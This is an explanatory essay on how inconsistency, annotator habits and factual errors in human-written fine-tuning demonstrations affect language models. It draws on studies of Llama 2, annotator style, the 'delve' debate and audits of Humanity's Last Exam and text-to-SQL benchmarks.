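# Consistency, Variation and Error in Human-Written Demonstration Responses

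## What is a demonstration, and what can go wrong with it?

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote for a language model to imitate. Developers of AI assistants collect demonstrations because they start from base models, which do not behave like assistants. A base model has only been trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Given a question, it continues the text in some plausible way, which may not be an answer. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, Nathan Lambert imagines a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz.

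Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the base model further on demonstrations, so that it gives a higher probability to the answers people wrote. The resulting tuned model replies that the capital of France is Paris. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts. They then asked people to rank the tuned model's outputs and used the rankings for a further round of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the RLHF Book, later stages of this kind can undo some, but not all, of the harm that poor demonstrations do.

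The writers who produce demonstrations are mostly contractors working from guidelines, which are written instructions on what a good answer is. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors with a screening test. Some of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's models, and for these the writer had to infer what the user wanted, or skip the request if it was too unclear. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering, 56 contractors supplied the data, and five of them supplied about half of it. Each demonstration took around 15 minutes. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) describes a Polish project that instead hired more than 50 graduates on employment contracts, trained new ones for four weeks, and had reviewers with doctorates check the work.

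By autumn 2026 developers were paying for professional expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a more mixed workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people who do the work after their day jobs. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people there invented prompts, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. One of them, a former marketing writer named Katya, was never told whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she joined.

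### The Llama 2 campaign

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta report that they started with public collections of demonstrations and found many of the example answers too poor and too uniform for training a model to hold a conversation. They got notably better results when they set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors to write a much smaller number of careful ones, stopping at 27,540.

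Meta carefully screened both the writers and their demonstrations. Applicants took four tests. The first lasted 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and applicants needed 90% on its first part to pass. In the last, they answered at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded the answers by hand. The guidelines required answers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. Reviewers then read the demonstrations, fixed small faults, and sent back, with comments, any that needed major changes.

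Even so, demonstrations from different vendors led to models of markedly different quality. The team also compared the human answers to 180 examples with answers sampled from the tuned model, and was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. Thomas Scialom, who led the tuning, said a year later on the podcast Latent Space that the model's answers were better most of the time. He first thought the writers must be bad, but after looking at their work he decided that they were fine and the model was good. He had a budget in the millions of dollars and had been planning to buy another 100,000 demonstrations, but Meta put its effort into comparisons between model outputs instead.

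Touvron and colleagues concluded that even proficient writers vary a good deal, and that a tuned model learns all of that variation, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". They also concluded that the model cannot write better than the best of those writers, though other researchers dispute this second claim.

The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than their fame suggests. The team gave no figures for the difference between vendors and no tally for the 180 comparisons. The remark about the tail-end comes from the paper's closing discussion. The supporting graph shows scores from Meta's own scoring model rising gradually during RLHF as the worst answers disappear. That fits the explanation, but it does not isolate bad demonstrations as the cause. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, adds that Meta never said how many writers it used or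 who they were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tail came from a few weak writers or from occasional poor work by all of them.

Meta acted on the conclusions in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tuning data made largely of model-written answers. For each prompt, the current model produced between 10 and 30 candidates, and a scoring model picked the best. Human-curated data made up a small remainder. The RLHF Book describes the same shift across the field, from human-written sets of about 10,000 examples, which were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, to large model-written sets, which now work best on most tasks. Human-written demonstrations are still used, as Mercor's ideal answers show.

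### Why training copies the bad with the good

The claim that a tuned model picks up poor answers along with good ones has a firmer basis than Meta's graph, namely the training loss, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning makes smaller. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ that is $T$ tokens long, the loss is

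$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the writer's token at position $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of this sum over all the demonstrations.

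Base models train on the same loss. The main difference in fine-tuning is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, as Meta did, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Developers also train on the demonstration set more than once. Touvron and colleagues made two passes, and Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen, so their model trained on each mistake in the set sixteen times.

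The formula contains only the writer's tokens and the model's probabilities for them. It has no term for whether the answer is true, who wrote it, or whether a reviewer had doubts. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses this as a weight of exactly 1 on every demonstration. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the target at each position, which gives probability 1 to the token the writer used and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. Standard fine-tuning therefore treats each token in the data as ideal and every other token as unacceptable.

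The same algebra shows that if the model gives the writer's token a probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The increase is proportional to 0.1 for a token in a true statement that already had a probability of 0.9, and to 0.99 for a token in a false statement that the model had rightly given a probability of 0.01. A single token of a surprising falsehood therefore changes the model more than a single token of a familiar truth.

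"Equally right" needs qualifying because the loss is a sum over tokens, so a longer demonstration counts for more. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) points this out about its own version of the formula. A wrong answer of 300 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as a correct one of 30.

### Temperature

A tuned model produces probabilities for the next token, and software picks a token from them. Temperature controls how randomly it picks. The software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model assigns 70% to a correct word and 30% to a wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the wrong word 30% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 16% of the time, at 0.2 a little over 1%, and near zero it always picks the most probable word. If the wrong word had the 70% instead, the software would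 pick it every time at a temperature near zero.

Whether randomness does harm depends on the prompt. Touvron and colleagues gave their models ten creative and ten factual prompts, drew 25 answers to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the wording overlapped. Over successive rounds of RLHF, the factual answers grew more alike, even at high temperatures. The creative answers stayed about as varied as those of the model tuned on demonstrations alone. This is a sensible outcome because a request for a poem can have many good answers, while a question about the capital of France has only one.

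### Four things that "noise" runs together

People who work with training data tend to call any inconsistency in it "noise". The word covers at least four different things, one of which is not a fault. The answers below, all invented, respond to the prompt "What are the common side effects of metformin?" Metformin is a tablet for type 2 diabetes.

| What the answer shows | Answer |
|---|---|
| A good answer | "Mostly stomach trouble: nausea, diarrhoea, less appetite. Taking it with food helps." |
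| Legitimate variety | "The usual ones are nausea, diarrhoea, stomach pain, loss of appetite and a metallic taste." |
| Random error | "Nausea, diarrhoea and a dry cough." |
| Systematic error | "Nausea, diarrhoea and low blood sugar." |
| Drift (the first writer, two months on) | "Nausea, diarrhoea. Ask your doctor." |
| Disagreement about the ideal | "Nausea and diarrhoea. Very rarely it causes lactic acidosis, which can kill. Get help at once if you are breathing fast or unusually drowsy." |

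The first two answers differ in nearly every word, and either would serve the person asking. Yet the loss treats "Mostly" as the only correct first word in one demonstration and "The" as the only correct one in the other. The model cannot give both words a probability of 100%, so with enough data its probabilities approach the frequencies with which writers used each. The usual way of checking data, which is to have two people do the same item and count how often they agree, also does not work when good answers vary this much. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* explains that agreement scores were not calculated because they do not suit most tasks where people write free text.

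An error is an answer that is wrong by a standard its writer would accept. For example, a dry cough is a well-known side effect of some blood pressure tablets, but a writer who mixes up two drugs might say otherwise. They would correct the answer if shown a reference book.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the style or quality of demonstrations over the course of a campaign. Detecting it requires comparing answers written at different times. For example, "Nausea, diarrhoea. Ask your doctor." is curt but true, and a reviewer might well pass it. The reviewer would have to compare it with what the same person wrote two months earlier to notice that the writer has dropped the advice about food and added a stock phrase. Drift can also improve demonstrations, as writers get used to the guidelines.

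Disagreement about the ideal is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else. The writer who adds the warning about lactic acidosis may think it negligent to leave it out, while a colleague may think that it frightens people and does not answer a question about *common* effects. Neither has any fact wrong. A rough test for telling this apart from variety is whether each writer would be happy to sign the other's answer. The writers of the first two answers in the table would be, but these two would not.

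Guidelines can settle such a dispute within one campaign, but companies settle it differently. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in their training data, while Meta told its writers to prioritize harmlessness. One campaign could therefore have rejected a demonstration that the other considered exemplary.

### Random and systematic error

The claims about dry cough and low blood sugar are both false, and a reviewer looking at one demonstration at a time would treat them alike, but their effects on a model can be very different. Random errors differ from writer to writer and have no common direction. Systematic errors are mistakes that many writers share, or that one writer makes repeatedly. Metformin rarely causes low blood sugar when taken by itself, but writers could come to share the belief that it does because some other diabetes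 drugs do.

If a hundred writers answered the metformin question and ten of them each added a different false symptom, a model that matched their answers closely would give each false symptom a probability of about 1%. At a temperature near zero, it would produce none of them. But if sixty of the writers added the same false symptom, low blood sugar, the model would repeat that mistake every time at the same temperature. Hiring another thousand writers from the same pool would not fix it.

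Real campaigns seldom give one prompt to a hundred people. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) study how to train on data from people of uneven reliability. They note in *REALM* that, under a fixed budget, each item commonly gets one answer from one person, which rules out a majority vote. Random errors can then cancel only across similar prompts, to the extent that the model generalises between them. Their experiments use fixed labels, such as multiple-choice options, rather than free text, but they make the same distinction between kinds of error. In one simulation, a person who errs picks among the wrong options at random. In another, each person errs in a fixed way, so anyone who knew the person and the true answer could predict the mistake. Standard fine-tuning discards the record of who gave each answer, which would reveal the second pattern.

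One person's habits can affect more of a dataset than the size of the workforce suggests. Five contractors supplied about half of the *WebGPT* data, or about a tenth each on average. A misconception held by any one of them could recur throughout that person's share.

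## How much do writers differ, and does the model pick up their habits?

A writer's habits recur across their demonstrations, just as their misconceptions do. Suppose two competent writers answer the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The first opens with "Good news, this is fixable!", numbers the steps, recommends salt and ends by offering more help. The second starts with the answer, writes two plain sentences, recommends white vinegar and adds that old stains may not come out completely. Both answers are fine, but if the first writer treats every prompt this way, several hundred demonstrations will have the same cheerful opening and numbered steps, and any that deal with stains will recommend salt.

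Writers' responses differ in length, opening phrases, use of lists, formality and hedging (softening claims with words such as "may" and "probably"). Writers also favour different solutions, so one programmer writes a loop by hand where another calls a library function. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model all these habits along with the content of the responses.

### Measuring a habit

The simplest way to measure writers' habits is to count features of their writing. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, did this with the short explanations people wrote for each of their decisions in two language tasks. In one task, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, they scored how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. Four people did each task.

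Chen and colleagues computed 20 features of every explanation, including its length, average sentence length, punctuation, hedges, use of "I" and the share of the original sentences' words that it repeated. They measured vocabulary variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so it is only a fair comparison between texts of similar length.

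No single feature identified anyone. On average, the writer's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in a feature in the sentence task and 13% in the question task. Both figures are higher than chance would produce. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the writers' names among the explanations of each item 5,000 times, the average was below 1%.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, can identify a writer by combining many weak clues. Using 20 features of a single explanation, one classifier identified the right writer 50% of the time in the sentence task and 77% in the question task, where guessing would give 25%. A second classifier used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, after Chen and colleagues had removed much of what came from the original sentences. In the sentence task, it was right 57% of the time with one explanation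 and 96% with the average of 50 by the same person. In the question task, averaging ten explanations was enough for a perfect score. Some of that accuracy came from the writers' decisions rather than their prose, because the embeddings included the scores, and one person gave low scores far more often than the others. Still, a reviewer who reads one demonstration at a time can easily miss a habit that would be obvious in a batch of fifty.

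### Do models make use of the writer's habits?

Before chat assistants existed, researchers worried that a model can seem to have learned a task when it has learned the writers' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which paid workers had written questions or sentences and a model had to choose the right answer or label. OpenBookQA has about 5,500 science questions by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA has about 11,000 questions by 132 people. MNLI has about 400,000 pairs of sentences by 380 people, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The model was BERT, a small language model that was strong at the time.

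Geva and colleagues first attached the writer's ID to every example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain is small enough to be chance. Who wrote a science question has no bearing on the science, but an ID could help if, for example, one writer tends to make the correct option the longest.

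In practice a model seldom gets a writer's ID, so Geva and colleagues next tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. They trained it to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false attributions. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

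To test BERT on new writers, they took five less productive writers at a time, removed all their work from the training data, and compared accuracy on their questions with accuracy on a random selection of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases. The OpenBookQA groups contained only about 40 to 130 questions each and the results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable, but all five were large.

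To check whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's questions into the training data, removing other questions to keep its size constant. If the questions were hard in themselves, a few examples should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed to see how that person wrote. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, they think because MNLI is larger and isn't dominated by a few writers. I would add that the gains on the first two datasets may partly reflect each writer's favourite subjects, which the experiment cannot separate from wording.

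### Habits that come from the guidelines

Some habits that look personal come from the employer. Guidelines usually include sample items, and writers copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, followed up the 2019 work by collecting the guidelines for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, and identifying the most common word pattern in each set of samples. On average, 73% of the samples shared a single pattern, and about 60% of the items that workers wrote had it too. Sometimes the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the samples. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the sample questions in the guidelines asked for a name ("What is the name of..."), compared with 57% of the questions in the training data.

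A pattern may be common because it is the natural way to ask the question, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without samples. When students had to ask about the duration of an event, 38% of their questions used "how long" without samples and 68% with them. For Quoref, the share of questions about names rose from 8% to 32%. The use of "how long" is therefore partly natural phrasing, but the samples also had a large effect. The group was small, though the effect was in the same direction for both datasets.

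The copying also affected models. When Parmar and colleagues trained models on only the questions that followed the pattern, the models averaged 55.9 on new questions that followed it and 42.2 on those that did not. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. A larger version of their main model, T5, had an even smaller gap, but a larger version of another model, BART, did no better than the small one.

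Developers who commission demonstrations give their writers sample answers. If every sample begins by restating the question, many writers, including new ones, will probably do the same. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random selection from a growing pool of earlier answers.

### Can a model learn to write like one person?

In both of these older studies, people wrote questions and models chose or extracted answers, which differs considerably from people writing demonstrations and models imitating them. Chen and colleagues studied something closer to this. They tuned a separate copy of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, on each person's decisions and explanations, using 250 to 300 examples per person. They also tuned a single shared model on everyone's explanations, with a label in the prompt to indicate whose style to use. Then they had the models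 explain new items and ran the output, in groups of 20 explanations, through a classifier trained on the original human explanations.

The table shows the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended writer. Guessing would give 0.25.

| Model and training | Sentence task | Question task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, one copy per writer | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3, shared by all four | 0.31 | 0.80 |
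| Llama 3.2, one copy per writer | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2, shared by all four | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A few hundred examples were therefore enough for a model to pick up one person's manner, but the imitation was hard to see in any single answer. Chen and colleagues showed another language model one output from a copy trained on a single writer's examples, next to all four writers' own explanations of the same item. It matched the output to the right writer about 30% of the time in the sentence task and 51% in the question task.

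The shared model is the better guide to assistants, because developers pool the work of all their writers. In three of the four comparisons, pooling blurred the writers together or nearly so, even though the prompt named the person to imitate, which developers do not normally do. A tuned model's output roughly follows the frequencies in its data, so a writer's habits will appear fairly often if that person wrote a tenth of the set, but rarely if they contributed only a little.

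An exception is when the prompt itself reveals who the writer is. Geva and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes recognise a person from the questions they write. In some campaigns, the writers invent the prompts as well as the answers. If the writer who loves numbered steps also wrote most of the cooking prompts, the model could learn that cooking questions call for numbered steps, without being told who wrote them. It is unclear how often this happens in real campaigns, and evidence from four people writing short explanations is a narrow basis for conclusions about a workforce of hundreds.

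### Nigerian English and Llama 2

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for the habits of a whole workforce in Llama, Meta's widely used model. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, a platform run by the training-data supplier Scale AI. Chooi compared Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. If Nigerians helped to tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should show their influence. Chooi skipped Llama 3, which came out six weeks after the workers lost access and might still have used their work.

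Chooi generated text from the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using prompts from two public test sets. Chooi then counted bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "it is", in the four models' output and in two collections of human writing. The collections were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a sample of 8.9 million words from the Corpus of Contemporary American English.

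To compare two sets of counts, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of all bigrams that bigram $i$ makes up in two texts, and $M(i)$ is the average of the two shares, the distance is

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\log_2\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}}.$$

The distance is 0 for texts with identical bigram shares and 1 for texts with no bigrams in common. If "it is" and "it's a" were the only bigrams, and one text used "it is" 80% of the time and the other 20%, the distance would be about 0.53.

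Finally, Chooi subtracted each model's distance to Nigerian English from its distance to US English. The larger the result, the closer the model is to Nigerian English relative to US English.

| Model | Distance to US English | Distance to Nigerian English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
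| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

Before tuning, the difference was the same for both base models. Tuning raised it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a difference-in-differences of 0.0049. Economists use the same method to judge a policy, comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in one that did not. The method works only if the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

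Tuning moved both models further from both Nigerian and US English, but Llama 2's distance from Nigerian English grew less than its distance from US English. Chooi describes this as a move toward Nigerian English, which is true only in relative terms. The shifts are also tiny compared with the distances themselves, which are about 0.7, and without margins of error, readers cannot tell whether a different set of prompts would have reversed them.

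Chooi ranked the bigrams that most strongly linked Nigerian English with Llama 2. These were more common in the Nigerian collection than in the US one, and tuning had made them more common in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. The top ten included "it is" and "is not", while the top ten linking US English with Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the avoidance of contractions with schooling in Nigeria, where most people learn English in class and formal English is a mark of education. Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions, which would not be expected if tuning made every model more formal. However, Chooi also cites a 2018 survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian institution used contractions in their writing, and the finding rests on a ranked list of bigrams rather than a direct count of contractions.

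I find the case for a Nigerian influence suggestive but weak. Its first premise is a guess, since Meta has not said who wrote for Llama 2. Chooi's evidence that Meta used Scale AI is that many AI companies did and that Meta later bought 49% of the company. Even if Meta did use Scale AI, some of the human data behind Llama 3.1 could date from before the closure.

A bigger difficulty is that Meta changed much else between the two models. Llama 2 learned from human demonstrations, but models wrote most of Llama 3's tuning data. Meta also changed the method for learning from comparisons. Any of these changes could have made Llama 3.1 chattier, and the difference-in-differences estimate would include that in the effect of the absence of Nigerians. Chooi acknowledges that the pipelines differ and proposes a cleaner experiment, in which workforces from different countries tune identical base models.

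The two human collections differ in subject and genre as well as in dialect, as Chooi acknowledges. The table shows that both base models are closer to Nigerian English than to US English before any tuning. This is odd for models trained on a web where American English predominates, and it may reflect those other differences. The US collection contains fiction, and the bigrams on the US side of the ranking include "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which sound like storytelling. Some of the features that look American may therefore come from fiction.

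### Where did "delve" come from?

The best-known claim about a workforce's habits is Alex Hern's suggestion, in the Guardian in 2024, that ChatGPT overused "delve" because the word is common in Nigerian business English and African workers had supplied its example answers. If true, this would be a clear case of a model copying its writers.

Chooi's data cannot settle whether Nigerian workers were the source of the models' "delve". The word was about four times as common in the Nigerian collection as in the US one, but the Nigerian figure rests on five bigrams. Since a "delve" in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams, that is about three uses of the word. The tuned Llama 2 produced seven such bigrams and the tuned Llama 3.1 produced twelve from a similar amount of text. If Nigerian workers were the source, Llama 2 should have produced more than Llama 3.1. Chooi notes that tuning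 multiplied the rate by more for Llama 2, but rightly draws no conclusion, because the base Llama 2 had produced only one of these bigrams and the base Llama 3.1 only two.

Larger collections of text do not support Hern's argument. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched samples of English from around the world, most of them about a million words long, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no variety in which the words were especially common. However, Hern was writing about business English, and news articles are a poor test of that.

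The overuse also appears in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human writing in 34 languages. A verb meaning something like "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of them. A regional habit of English cannot directly explain this, although a model might carry a preference it learned in English into other languages.

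The workers may also have influenced the model's style without writing anything, since people who rank a model's answers can teach it a style they never use by preferring it. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times against 4. They then showed 400 people pairs of abstracts of equal length, one with many of the words that tuning had made more common and one with few. To resemble the people who do this work for AI companies, the participants were recruited from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, Juzek and Ward found that the rest chose the version with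 more of these words 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight, but training on many rankings could amplify it.

This makes ranking a plausible route but does not rule out demonstrations, because the tuned Llama 3.2 had been through both kinds of training. It also does not show that the preference is specific to Africa, because the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere. An earlier, smaller experiment by Juzek and Ward with participants in India found no significant preference. They suggest that hurried raters anywhere might take certain words as a sign of quality. To separate the two routes, researchers would need a model saved after supervised fine-tuning but before it learned from rankings. The Allen Institute for AI publishes such intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders could count uses of "delve" at each stage.

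## Where do factual mistakes come from, and do specialist writers make fewer?

False statements are a more serious fault in demonstrations than overused words such as "delve", which are mostly an annoyance. Writers include false statements for several reasons, not all of which involve carelessness.

### How a false statement gets in

Sometimes writers make mistakes because they do not realize they lack a piece of knowledge. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, give an example from BIRD, a collection of English questions about databases, each paired with a query that a person wrote in the database language SQL to answer it. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The writer thought this meant "K-12", but the K stands for kindergarten, so the query also counts kindergarten children.

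Other mistakes come from not checking, which takes time. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a similar collection, one question is about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The person who wrote the query typed the coordinates in the wrong order, so it looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. Anyone who reread the query with the manual open would have caught this.

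The clearest evidence of time pressure concerns reviewers rather than writers. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, wrote Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions for testing AI models. The questions were too hard for the best models of the time, and each has an answer and an explanation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that reviewers did not have to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for questions this hard.

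A careful writer can still copy a faulty source. One HLE question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, and the explanation cites the American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, read the standard and concluded the one-hour limit applies only to vials, and that staff should use an opened ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects the mistake came from a misleading slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator.

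Employers can also give writers a faulty source. Some questions in the BIRD collection come with background notes, and *SALUS* (2026), a study of its errors, mentions one question whose notes name the racing driver Alex Yoong instead of Michael Schumacher.

Some answers are true when written but later become false. In February 2023, Jupiter had more known moons than any other planet. That May, astronomers announced 62 new moons of Saturn, which put Saturn ahead. A demonstration from March 2023 that named Jupiter as the planet with the most known moons would have passed a fact-check, but a model tuned on it that summer would have learned something false.

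People also answer questions outside their field, and job titles can hide this. The panel that wrote expert answers for *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI models on women's health, included gynaecological surgeons and cancer specialists, but also orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. All are experienced medical professionals, so a recruiter who asked only for doctors would not notice the difference.

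Faulty sources and outdated knowledge tend to produce systematic errors because many writers can share them. Everyone who searches for the shelf life of an ampoule may find the same faulty slide, and everyone who trained before a medical guideline changed may remember the old version. Two writers are unlikely to make the same slip, such as swapping the same pair of coordinates.

### Why specialists' mistakes are hard to see

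A reader who cannot judge the substance of an answer has to rely on signs such as correct terminology, a confident tone and a detailed explanation. A specialist's answer usually has all of these, whether or not it is right.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, give a good example from their work checking and correcting HLE at the Chinese company Alibaba. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model, usually a smaller one, proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability

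$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{main}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

where $P_{\text{main}}$ and $P_{\text{draft}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the token. The question asks how often the main model accepts a token if the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so $r$ is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for the two jobs, and these produce slightly different numbers.

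The point about chips shows expertise, but the question was about the algorithm. A lay reader would probably find the wrong answer more convincing than the right one, because it seems to account for something a beginner would miss. Zhai and colleagues use the category "deceptive similarity" for superficially plausible reasoning with a subtle flaw, and have another category for wrong content stated with unjustified certainty.

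A web search does not always show that an answer is wrong. A reviewer who looked up the ampoule question might find the misleading slide and approve the answer, and FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often make the same mistake. Running code does not always help either, since the kindergarten query produces no error message and returns the name of a school.

Specialists who review each other's work can also reject correct answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which only one of an HLE question's reviewers knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper.

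### What audits have found

Dolly-15k is one of the best-known open sets of human-written demonstrations. Thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote its roughly 15,000 prompts and answers. According to DagsHub's copy of the dataset's description, the company told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which was allowed only for some kinds of task. This rule keeps out misleading slides from other websites, but it also means that employees whose main job was something else had to write a good deal from memory.

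*How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, by He, Garg and Mueller, describes using software to find bad answers in Dolly-15k. They wrote it for Cleanlab, which sells such software. Their examples show that the dataset contains bad answers but not how common these are, because the software searched for suspicious items instead of sampling at random.

Better figures exist for HLE and the SQL collections. Developers use these datasets mainly to test models, but each item has the same parts as a demonstration.

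| Human-written items | Who checked them | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, text-only chemistry and biology | FutureHouse's experts, with AI research tools | 29% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers per question (Phan and colleagues) | about 18% |
| HLE, whole public set | Students who solved samples of 200 questions (Phan and colleagues) | 15.4% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 examples | SQL experts at the company Arcwise | 32.3% |
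| BIRD Mini-Dev, the same examples | An AI agent, then people (Jin and Zhu) | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 examples | An AI agent, then people (Jin and Zhu) | 62.8% |

The HLE figures differ partly because the auditors counted different things. FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published research. Phan and colleagues, who include HLE's organisers, measured how often experts disagreed with the official answer. For the whole set, they passed each objection between the auditors, the question's author and the organisers until everyone agreed. On the health-related questions, their figure rises from 18% to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's 29%, if a single objection is enough to count against an answer. If the 15.4% rests on a single sample of 200, chance alone could also move it by about five points in either direction.

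HLE's error rate probably overstates how often experts are wrong, because of how the organisers selected the questions. They generally kept a question only if leading AI models failed it, and models will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts get 5% of their own answers wrong, and the models solve 85% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 questions, about 143 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones would be kept, so 26% of the kept questions would be faulty. The 5% and 85% are invented, but the real filter was about this strict. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

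The organisers also offered prizes of up to $5,000 a question. FutureHouse thinks the incentive to write questions that the models would get wrong led to trick questions that confused even their writers. One question is about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its listed answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this element, and it may be neither noble nor a gas. Ordinary demonstrations are not selected for defeating models, so their error rate could be much lower.

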